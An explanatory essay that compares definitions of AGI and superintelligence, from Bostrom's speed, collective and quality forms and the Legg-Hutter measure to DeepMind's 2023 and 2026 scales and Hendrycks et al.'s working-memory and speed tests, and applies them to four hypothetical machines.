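A machine whose parts are ten million times faster than a brain's would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because brains make up for slow parts by using a huge number of them at once. Bostrom's 1998 paper gives an upper estimate of roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain, based on 100 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second on each connection and 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at about 10¹⁴ by comparing the human retina with computer vision programs. A single 2 GHz processor that performed one operation per cycle would need 14 hours to match one second of brain activity on Moravec's figure, and over a year and a half on the higher one. Real chips do many operations per cycle and companies can connect many chips, which can close the gap, but how fast a machine thinks also depends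 on its program.

Size is another hardware advantage. If a signal has to cross a brain and come back within a hundredth of a second, the brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system with the same limit could be as big as a dwarf planet. The software advantages come mostly from copying. A billion copies of a program could share their memories every hour, so that each copy knew what the others had learned. They could also share a single goal, which the members of human organisations rarely do. And an artificial mind might have specialised modules for engineering or business strategy, as our brains have for vision.

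Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorts the advantages differently. He defines a hardware advantage as anything beyond the minimum hardware that would give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain. This gives "faster" and "larger" a clear baseline, though nobody knows what it is. For uploads, he cites a range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second, a ten-million-fold difference. An AGI might need much less, because its designers can use any program that works and don't have to imitate a brain.

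Self-improvement is a separate category of advantage in Sotala's paper and includes better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to the mind's motivation. The remaining categories are cooperation among copies and the handicaps of human thinking, such as bias. Other writers treat self-improvement as a criterion for superintelligence or a route to it, but it can also be an advantage that a digital mind could use whether or not it was already superintelligent.

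### Could more working memory mean better thinking?

Bostrom says human working memory holds four or five chunks of information. He warns that comparing it directly with RAM, the memory that holds the data a computer is using, would be "misleading". A person with four items in mind is thinking about all of them, while a laptop can hold the text of thousands of books in RAM and do nothing with most of it.

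Bostrom nevertheless considers it clear that digital minds could have larger working memories than ours. He adds that this might let them intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people can handle only by "plodding calculation".

Suppose a patient takes eight drugs. A doctor can look up the 28 pairs and 56 groups of three one at a time, keeping only a few drugs in mind at once. But if a problem arises only when five particular drugs are combined, she will miss it unless she thinks to check groups of five. A mind that could consider all eight drugs at once, along with what each does in the body, might notice the problem immediately, as we notice that a picture is crooked without measuring it. It would also have a better idea of which combinations were worth checking.

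Writing notes on paper solves the storage problem, but the doctor can still think about only a few of her notes at a time, so this doesn't give her the view of the whole.

The more serious difficulty is that a larger working memory may need far more processing power before it improves thinking. A mind that compares every item with every other has 6 pairs to consider if it holds 4 items, and about 50 million if it holds 10,000. If it considers every possible combination, each additional item doubles the work. Bostrom's "might" seems about right, and only tests can show whether a particular AI model uses its memory to improve its thinking.

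### Is speed enough?

Suppose a researcher works 2,000 hours a year. At 100 times human speed, the same work takes 20 hours. But if a tenth of the year goes on waiting for experiments, those 200 hours remain, and only the other 1,800 shrink, to 18. The total is 218 hours, so the researcher finishes about 9 times sooner instead of 100 times. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

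$$\text{overall gain} = \frac{1}{w + \frac{1-w}{s}}$$

where *w* is the share of the original time that goes on waiting and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

| Share spent waiting | Gain at 10 times human speed | Gain at 100 times | Gain at 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

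If a tenth of a project's time at human speed is spent waiting, a mind 10,000 times faster than a human would finish it only slightly sooner than one 100 times faster. A fast thinker could reduce the waiting somewhat by planning its experiments better or running several at once. The share of time spent waiting also depends on the field. It is close to zero in pure mathematics but large in medicine, where a speed superintelligence would spend most of its time waiting to see how patients respond.

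In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) makes a similar point. He imagines using a superfast mind to compute statistics about the names in a telephone directory as he turns the pages, and notes that his hands would turn them no faster than before. He suspects Bostrom of confusing a fast mind with a fast body. This seems unfair, because Bostrom expects fast minds to avoid the physical world for this reason. Wilks is more convincing when he doubts that a superfast diplomat would be a great success, because the other side would still have to think at its own pace.

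He also argues that speed cannot be sufficient, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. That is true of speed alone, but Bostrom's speed superintelligence must also be able to do everything a human intellect can do, which rules out calculators.

Vinge's dog is a better objection. It suggests that a mind has limits that more time does not remove, and if dogs have such limits, people may too. Bostrom accepts much of this. He thinks quality superintelligence is, in some vague sense, the most capable of the three forms, because it could solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone. But this example is about the number of writers rather than their speed, so we still don't know what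 one hack writer would produce in 10,000 years.

Quality superintelligence differs from speed superintelligence for any purpose we are likely to care about. In principle, quality reduces to speed, because a person with enough paper and time could carry out by hand every step of any computer program, including a superintelligent one. But at one operation a second, that person would need over 3 million years to do what Moravec estimated a brain can do in one second, and would not understand the result.

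Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can eventually do by building other minds. The three forms differ in direct reach. A speed superintelligence is good at long chains of steps that have to happen in order, while a collective one is good at work that divides into parts. But each form could in time develop the technology to create the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

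Wilks finds this odd because he sees speed and quality as independent. He says that AI has progressed through better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, not through faster processing alone. But Bostrom's argument only requires a fast researcher to make the same discoveries as a slow one, including those better theories and algorithms, in less time. A fast human mind could do this if people could eventually have made the discoveries at normal speed, whereas a fast dog could not, since dogs cannot do AI research.

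Bostrom notes that humanity already has the same indirect reach as a superintelligence if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. An AGI that could do the same research would have that reach too. Indirect reach therefore doesn't distinguish AGI from superintelligence, and the only remaining difference is how soon each could achieve what is within that reach.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage over people, and mentions the Spanish conquistadors. If this claim about power is right, a machine could defeat us without meeting Bostrom's definition, which requires a lead across many general domains.

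### AGI by ability, superintelligence by pace

The same system can be both AGI and a speed superintelligence. A system that does everything a person can do is AGI. If it does the same things 1,000 times faster, it is still AGI, because its abilities have not changed, but it is also a speed superintelligence. Two people could therefore use different terms for it and both be correct.

The overlap also means that a system could move between the two categories without learning anything. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom supposes that researchers stop improving a human-level AI's software and only upgrade its hardware, doubling its speed every 18 months. It would be about 100 times faster after ten years and 10,000 times faster after twenty. An owner who could afford enough faster hardware might get the same speedup immediately, and moving the system back to its old computer would make it an AGI again.

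This affects any forecast of the interval between AGI and superintelligence. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. Respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers were more doubtful, with medians of 5 percent and 50 percent.

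These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate large language models. Only 170 of the 549 people invited took part, and the question did not specify whether doing the same work much faster counts as greatly surpassing people. A respondent who thought it did would have had good reason to expect a short interval.

### The four test machines

| Machine | 1998 definition | General definition of 2014 | Speed form | Quality form |
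|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast machine | No | Doubtful | Just about | No |
| Large-memory machine | No | No | No | No, unless its thinking improves |
| Self-improving machine | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed machine | Yes | Yes | Description does not settle it | Yes, if its lead is large enough |

The fast machine, which has the ability of a median adult, is hard to classify. Its factor of 100 is two orders of magnitude, the least that "multiple" can mean, but Bostrom does not specify which human he means by "a human intellect". Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Speed superintelligence*, takes the phrase to mean a typical human mind, so the machine would qualify. But Bostrom presents the speed form as one kind of superintelligence, and his general definition compares the system with the best human minds, which a median adult may never match at any speed. His own examples avoid this conflict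 by starting with someone able to write a doctoral thesis. The machine is also hard to classify under the 1998 paper, because it fails the main definition but is close to what the paper calls weak superintelligence.

The large-memory machine is no faster than a person and is assumed to be no smarter, so it is not a superintelligence in any form. Even if its memory could eventually improve its thinking, the improvement would be slow because the machine runs at human speed. At one comparison a second, it would need about a year and seven months to compare each of its 10,000 items with every other. It would probably need more processing power as well as more memory to become a quality superintelligence.

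The self-improving machine does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because it excels only at AI research, and the definition requires excelling in many domains. It may well have the indirect reach of a superintelligence if its successors eventually become good at everything else, but humans may have the same reach if we eventually build a superintelligence.

The fixed machine meets both of Bostrom's general definitions, and none of his three forms requires it to improve itself. To be a quality superintelligence, it must also be at least as fast as "the typical human mind", as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*. It needs that speed anyway for tasks with a deadline. It might also be a collective superintelligence, if its designers had built it from thousands of smaller programs that worked together. Its results would not necessarily reveal this, but the general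 definition can be applied without knowing it.

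## Google DeepMind's scale and its 2026 definition

Bostrom's definitions are vague about how far a superintelligence must surpass people, and researchers at Google DeepMind have twice tried to be more concrete. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades AI systems by percentiles of human performance. A 2026 paper by a larger group compares superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. Shane Legg, who once saw no need for a clear definition of AGI, helped write both papers.

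### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate a system on two axes. Performance is how well it does its tasks compared with people, and generality is whether it can do a wide range of tasks or only a few. The thresholds below follow the summaries in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

| Level | Minimum performance | A general system at this level |
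|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4 | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Virtuoso AGI |
| 5 | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than nine in ten skilled adults. The same thresholds apply to narrow systems. The grammar checker Grammarly is an Expert Narrow AI, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso Narrow AI. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 reached only the Emerging level of AGI, because their abilities were broad but inconsistent.

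On this scale, superintelligence is the highest level of AGI. Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, not how it does it, so speed, memory and self-improvement count only if they improve its results. They grade autonomy separately, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, so a system that waits for human instructions can still reach the top level.

A machine only slightly better than the best human at every task would reach the scale's top level, ASI, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence has to "greatly outperform" the best human minds. The step from Virtuoso to ASI is still large. If a million people can program, 10,000 of them are above the 99th percentile, and a Virtuoso machine need not beat any of them.

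The scale compares machines with "skilled adults", and that choice can greatly affect their ratings. Suppose 1 percent of adults can prepare a company's accounts. A machine that does it as well as the median accountant is only Competent, but it is better than 99.5 percent of all adults, so it would be a Virtuoso if the scale compared it with everybody. This difference may be one reason the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds.

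The word "most" is another problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as requiring a general system to reach the threshold on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, a machine at the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and very bad at the other four is a Virtuoso AGI. Its abilities are jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Demis Hassabis would probably not call it AGI. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he complained that models were very strong in some things but "surprisingly weak and flawed in other areas", and he wanted an AGI to be consistent.

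Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. They propose five levels of breadth, one of which requires a system to operate in the majority of human cognitive domains. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a category between narrow and general, and gives medical language models such as Med-Gemini as early examples. Either change would better describe systems whose abilities are uneven across domains.

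### The definition of 2026

Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) in June 2026, and the group has since revised it. The paper defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It equates this level with Competent AGI, but Morris and colleagues define Competent AGI by comparison with skilled adults. The median human cannot prepare company accounts or translate from Finnish, so the 2026 definition sets a lower standard for any task that takes training.

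Google DeepMind's 2026 definition describes ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. That group is about as large as a specialised research field or a big corporation. The ASI would also take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". If there were 30,000 experts, it would have to beat 300,000 years of expert work within a year.

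Bostrom once did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a conversation with it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the human side use its best individual wherever a group would do worse. The ASI may also be a collective of millions of copies.

This description includes speed only as a limit on how long the job takes, and it leaves out the other two features that popular accounts associate with superintelligence. An ASI could meet the time limit without thinking faster than a person, for instance by dividing the work among many copies or by needing fewer experiments.

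The limit cannot apply literally to every task. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the constraints on any ASI, because some experiments cannot be simulated precisely enough and have to be run. The factor of ten makes sense only for work that consists mostly of thinking.

Working memory and processing speed appear in a separate list of advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power:

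- An AI can take in and produce information quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, either by doing each step sooner or by doing more steps at once.
- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can memorise much more.
- It can move to another computer, perhaps while running.
- Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned.
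- Copies can share what they learn at high speed.

The entry on memory combines long-term knowledge with working memory, the amount of information a system can work with at once. Its example, that current systems have memorised large parts of the internet, is evidence only of long-term knowledge.

More speed might even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite N. Lawrence's argument that people must form deep models of the world and of each other because they communicate slowly. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may not need such models and may never form them. Training on human data seems to give AI systems some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

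The paper treats self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, not as a criterion for ASI. It uses the term very broadly, for three mechanisms that it compares with human evolution. In the "genetic" kind, an AI improves the code or hardware designs of its successors. In the "memetic" kind, it produces something reusable, such as a proof, a software tool or a page of notes, that saves effort later. The paper's example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. In the "cooperative" kind, specialists divide the work and use what they save to specialise further. The paper's example here is Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

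By this standard, any AI that keeps useful notes is improving itself a little, and so is any person who keeps a diary. The standard may be a good way to study progress, but self-improvement defined this broadly can't be used to distinguish ASI from AGI, just as ordinary learning can't.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues ground their definitions in a measure of intelligence that two of them, Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007:

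$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, the person or machine whose intelligence we want to measure.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning a world together with a rule for giving rewards in it. A maze, a game of chess and a shop that has to make a profit could all be environments.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could in principle simulate, and Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results for all of them.
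- *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The score is a weighted total of how well the agent does in every possible environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so success in a 10-bit environment counts 32 times as much as success in a 15-bit one.

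Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An agent that earns 0.6 in each scores 0.525. A jagged agent that earns 1 in the simplest, 0.2 in the next and 0 in the most complex scores 0.55, so it counts as more intelligent even though it fails completely in one environment. Genewein and colleagues accept that intelligence can rise smoothly on this measure while a system's abilities on particular tasks remain uneven.

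Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum because nothing in the score's formula marks human level or the start of superintelligence. Scores range from almost zero to that of AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition achieves the highest possible score. Algorithms that approximate AIXI improve gradually as they get more computing power. The researchers conclude that they need no exact thresholds for AGI and ASI, only a large gap between the two. This is reasonable in a paper about how AI might develop, but it wouldn't help two companies whose contract depends on whether a particular system is an ASI.

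Nobody can calculate the score of a real agent, such as GPT-6 or a chess grandmaster, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find the complexity of all of them. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the measure literally, but it supports the idea that an agent is more intelligent if it does well at more kinds of tasks.

The formula also does not measure how fast an agent thinks. The agent and its environment take turns, and the environment waits for the agent's next move. Two agents that make the same moves get the same score even if one needs a second and the other a century. The requirement that an ASI work ten times faster than the experts therefore has no basis in the measure. Memory does affect the score, because an agent that forgets earlier information will lose rewards in environments where it matters later. But memory beyond what the tasks require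 does not raise the score.

### How one system gets different labels

A system that performs as well as a 90th-percentile specialist in every field, from surgery planning to tax law, would be labeled differently depending on which humans we compare it with.

| Reference group | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The median adult | Far ahead in every specialised field | More than AGI, in the sense of 2026 |
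| Skilled adults in each field | Ahead of nine in ten | Expert AGI |
| The best individual in each field | Behind | Not ASI on the scale of 2023 |
| Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Probably far behind | Not ASI in the sense of 2026 |

No human is an expert in everything, so a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks could also be called superhuman. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence. They place it between their AGI and their ASI, and don't divide that gap into further levels because their purpose doesn't require it. The gap is wide, running from a machine slightly better than an ordinary person to one that outperforms any individual but not a large research field. On the 2023 scale, a machine that outperforms every individual is already an ASI.

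The lower end of the gap is also blurred. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. If so, AGI will arrive when the last abilities reach the human median, and by then the system will be superhuman at many other tasks. The first AGI may therefore look to its users like a superintelligence with a few remaining weaknesses, which is probably one reason people disagree about whether a system is AGI.

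Another difficulty is that people become more capable as their tools improve. A group of humans could even match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To prevent this, Genewein and colleagues limit the human experts to 2010 technology and ten years of work, which they consider too little to build an ASI first.

One drawback of a fixed date is that the comparison becomes easier as technology advances. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, did not exist in 2010. A small laboratory that uses it today might predict protein shapes better than a very large group from 2010. In principle, a system could one day qualify as an ASI and still do worse than an ordinary company with up-to-date AI tools.

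Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans helping it. This definition needs no fixed date, because the helpers can use whatever tools exist. The researchers rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster would fail the test if it still played slightly better with a grandmaster's advice. The researchers also thought the definition could mislead people, since even an ASI that gained nothing from human thinking would need humans to use it for things they find worthwhile.

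### Could speed and numbers be enough?

Suppose AI models stopped improving on the day AGI arrived, and companies could only run more copies of it. The version of this thought experiment that 一色 (2026) reports in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック* starts with 1,000 AGIs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and round the result down from 11.25. At that rate there would be 100 million AGIs after five years. In the revised paper they imagine millions or billions of copies that also run much faster, and find it "hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI, even if each copy stayed at human level.

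The amount of work would be no obstacle. At human speed, 100 million AGIs could do 300,000 years of work in about a day, or in 16 minutes if each ran 100 times faster.

The work might still not be good enough, because the ASI has to beat experts and these AGIs have the ability of a median human. They could study, and ordinary people can solve many problems with training and patience, but it is much less clear that these AGIs could replace the few hundred best mathematicians in a field. Identical copies may also share the same blind spots. Human groups benefit from having members with different skills, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of similar models could gain the same benefit.

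Genewein is more guarded in his November 2026 essay and does not guarantee that speed and numbers will be enough. According to *Что будет после AGI*, his more cautious estimate, which allows for physical and economic limits, is that the number of available agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within a decade. A task that costs $1 billion in computing today might cost $1,000 by then. But Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* reports that larger groups can be harder to coordinate and that false information can spread through them. The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical still, and in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) he doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability.

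Alexander Lerchner, a member of Genewein's group, raises the most serious doubt. He suspects that an "abstraction barrier" would confine AI systems trained on human writing to the concepts people already have. The paper illustrates this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. Such a model would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation, and it seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the barrier exists, the superhuman abilities of current models might come entirely from speed and memory.

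Genewein and colleagues think that a large collective could become an ASI despite the barrier. This is hard to reconcile with their test. Human experts invent new concepts, so a collective of AIs that couldn't do this would lose to them on any problem that required a new concept. The collective could still qualify if such problems were rare, because an ASI only has to win on "virtually all" tasks. How rare they are is unknown, but they include some of the most important problems in science.

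According to 一色, Genewein and colleagues do not expect progress to stop exactly at human level, because that would require several bottlenecks to be hard barriers at the same time. They think, with low confidence, that AI will either stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI.

### Is human intelligence general?

Both Google DeepMind papers compare a machine's generality with people's, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are not general. The colleagues include Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. They say that evolution specialised us for survival, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is bad at chess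 by computer standards, and it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him.

They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that the existing definitions of AGI fail at least one of these requirements:

- Definitions that use human abilities as the standard are inconsistent, because they call something general that is not.
- The Legg-Hutter measure and one definition from Morris and colleagues are not feasible, because a machine with limited resources cannot be good at so many tasks.
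- OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. The definition emphasizes learning new tasks quickly rather than being good at everything from the start.

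Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because what a brain could do with unlimited resources is weak evidence of what people can do.

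But AGI does not require people to be general in this sense. "General" can mean covering many kinds of things rather than all of them, as it does in "general store". Genewein and colleagues likewise mean tasks "of human interest", which excludes most of the problems that Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind. To the complaint that they are only arguing about a word, Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field, and that the belief in human generality has led people to aim for machines that imitate us. This is a fair criticism of AGI as a goal but a weaker objection to AGI as a label. It is weaker still for ASI, which has to go beyond human abilities anyway.

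Their case against the Legg-Hutter measure is less convincing. The measure's real weakness is that it cannot be computed, but they rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single method works best for every problem. The usual form of the theorem gives all problems equal weight, so a method's losses on some cancel its gains on others. The Legg-Hutter measure gives simpler environments more weight, so one agent can be better than another on average. AIXI has the highest average without being the best in every environment. The measure also scores weak agents, so it does not depend on anyone building a machine that is good at everything.

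SAI has a reference-group problem too, because Goldfeder and colleagues would have to specify which humans it must exceed. They say that speed of adaptation provides a clear way to measure progress, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important and which to test. "Speed" is also ambiguous, because it could mean how little time a machine needs to learn a task or how few lessons it needs. A machine that thinks 100 times faster than a person might learn Finnish in a hundredth of the time but need just as many lessons.

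### The four test machines

The fast machine fits the 2026 description of AGI almost perfectly, since it matches the median adult at everything. On the 2023 scale, it is Emerging or Competent, depending on how many of the chosen tasks require training. It is not an ASI under either definition. It does 100 years of work in one year, while the experts in our example do 300,000 years of work in the same time. Three thousand copies of the machine could work as many hours as the experts, but they would still lack the experts' skill.

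The large-memory machine is also an AGI and not an ASI. Genewein and colleagues would list its 10,000-item memory as an advantage, but our example assumes that it still reasons like an ordinary person.

The self-improving machine is below human level at everything except AI research, so it is a narrow AI on the 2023 scale, perhaps a very good one. It is neither AGI nor SAI. Its successors might become ASIs without ever resembling a median human.

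The fixed machine is an ASI on the 2023 scale because it outperforms everyone at every cognitive task. It probably meets the 2026 definition too, but its description does not include how long it takes to solve problems. If it took nine years to solve a problem that would take the experts ten, and found a better solution, it would outperform them but fall short of the definition's factor of ten. Genewein and colleagues introduce that factor with "say", so they presumably would not exclude the machine for this reason alone.

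The ban on changing the fixed machine does not change its label. But if the machine keeps its proofs and reuses them, it is already improving itself in the "memetic" sense, and its owners could prevent that only by deleting its work.

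## Working memory and speed as requirements for AGI

Google DeepMind's definitions count memory and speed only where they improve a machine's results. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, test memory and speed directly. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". To qualify, a machine needs human-level working memory and speed, however good it is at everything else.

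### Ten abilities, ten points each

The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that grew out of a century of statistical work on test results. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Someone with a large vocabulary usually does well on general knowledge too, but may be slow at crossing out every letter "a" on a page, so vocabulary and general knowledge belong to one group and crossing out letters to another. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper has more than thirty authors, including Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory.

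Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities, leave out physical ones such as touch and movement, and give each domain ten points. They count a machine as an AGI if it scores all 100 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
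| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The paper dates from October 2025, so it has no scores for 2026 models, and the summary on the project's website mentions only the same two models. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) still cite the totals of 27 and 57 percent as evidence of rapid progress, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also takes its scores from this table. A current model would probably do better than GPT-5, but these figures don't show by how much.

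Most points are all or nothing. For example, one of the ten points for working memory requires a score of at least 85 percent on a test in which the machine follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time. Reasoning is graded a little more finely. It includes Raven's matrices, which are puzzles with a figure missing from a pattern, in one version with pictures and another in words. On each version, a machine gets no points for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points for scoring above that.

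A perfect score is harder to get than "well-educated adult" suggests. It requires competition-level algebra and some multivariable calculus, and for each of the ten speed points, the machine has to be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. About half of well-educated adults are slower than that on any one test. If the ten results were independent, only about one in a thousand of them would get all ten points. The results are correlated, so the real share must be higher, but most would still lose at least one point. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 points describe a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, rather than anyone with a college degree.

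### What the memory and speed tests contain

The working memory tests for text are easy. In one, the machine has to put "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" in alphabetical order. In another, it starts with the list 10, 20, 30, adds 40 and reverses the result. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got the full two points for text. The other eight points are for sounds, images, video, and combinations of these. GPT-5 got only two of those eight points, so its total of 4 out of 10 is not evidence of poor working memory for text.

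Long-term memory storage is a separate domain from working memory, although popular accounts confuse the two. The machine has to remember something in a new session, without tools such as internet search. In many of the tests, it must do so after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. It might have to recall a phone number, the plot of a short story or a user's dislike of a certain phrase. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

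Language models can read a book in seconds, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got the speed points for reading, writing and arithmetic. But the other seven speed tests cover skills such as reacting quickly, spotting small differences and moving a virtual mouse. Several of these involve pictures or sounds, which GPT-4 could not process and GPT-5 processed slowly. The time a model spends "thinking" before it answers also counts, so a model that takes a minute to decide which of two numbers is larger fails that test, even if it gets the answer right.

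### What remains for superintelligence

Human-level memory and speed are already criteria for AGI in this paper, so only superhuman levels could mark a superintelligence, and the paper includes no such criterion. A machine a thousand times faster than a person gets the same ten points for speed as one that is exactly as fast.

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a large lead over people in "virtually all domains of interest", which does not mention memory or speed. Bostrom's phrase more naturally refers to fields such as science, business and social skills than to the ten domains of the test, and they do not connect the two. If the phrase did mean those ten domains, a superintelligence would need a large lead in nearly all of them, probably including memory, speed or both.

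The two definitions also allow a superintelligence that is not an AGI, although people usually assume that any superintelligence is one. "Virtually all" leaves room for exceptions in the definition of superintelligence, but an AGI must score all 100 points. A machine that outclassed every physicist, lawyer and novelist but forgot each conversation as soon as it ended might well be a superintelligence, but it would score at most 90 and so would not be an AGI.

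Hendrycks and colleagues put self-improvement in a separate category, "recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development and create markedly more advanced systems without human input. They note that some of the types of AI they define could arrive before or after AGI, and that recursive AI could potentially lead to superintelligence. Their definitions therefore treat self-improvement as a possible route to superintelligence, but not as a criterion for it or for AGI.

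### How psychologists measure working memory

The simplest test of working memory is to read out a list of digits or words and ask the person to repeat it, using longer lists until they fail. People can often repeat more than four digits because a familiar group of digits counts as one item.

The n-back task requires people to update their memory as well. They see letters one at a time and decide whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. This is a short 2-back sequence:

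| Position | Letter | Letter two places earlier | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | None | No match |
| 2 | K | None | No match |
| 3 | B | B | Match |
| 4 | T | K | No match |
| 5 | K | B | No match |
| 6 | T | T | Match |
| 7 | T | K | No match |

Before position 6, a person must hold T and K in mind, in that order. The new T matches the older letter, so the answer is "match". The person then drops the old T and keeps K and the new T. Positions 5 and 7 are lures because their letters appeared recently but at the wrong distance, three places earlier for position 5 and one place earlier for position 7. Someone who falls for a lure has remembered the letter but lost track of its position.

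Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If only a fifth of the letters were matches, a person who always answered "no match" would be right 80 percent of the time. Psychologists use a measure of sensitivity instead:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

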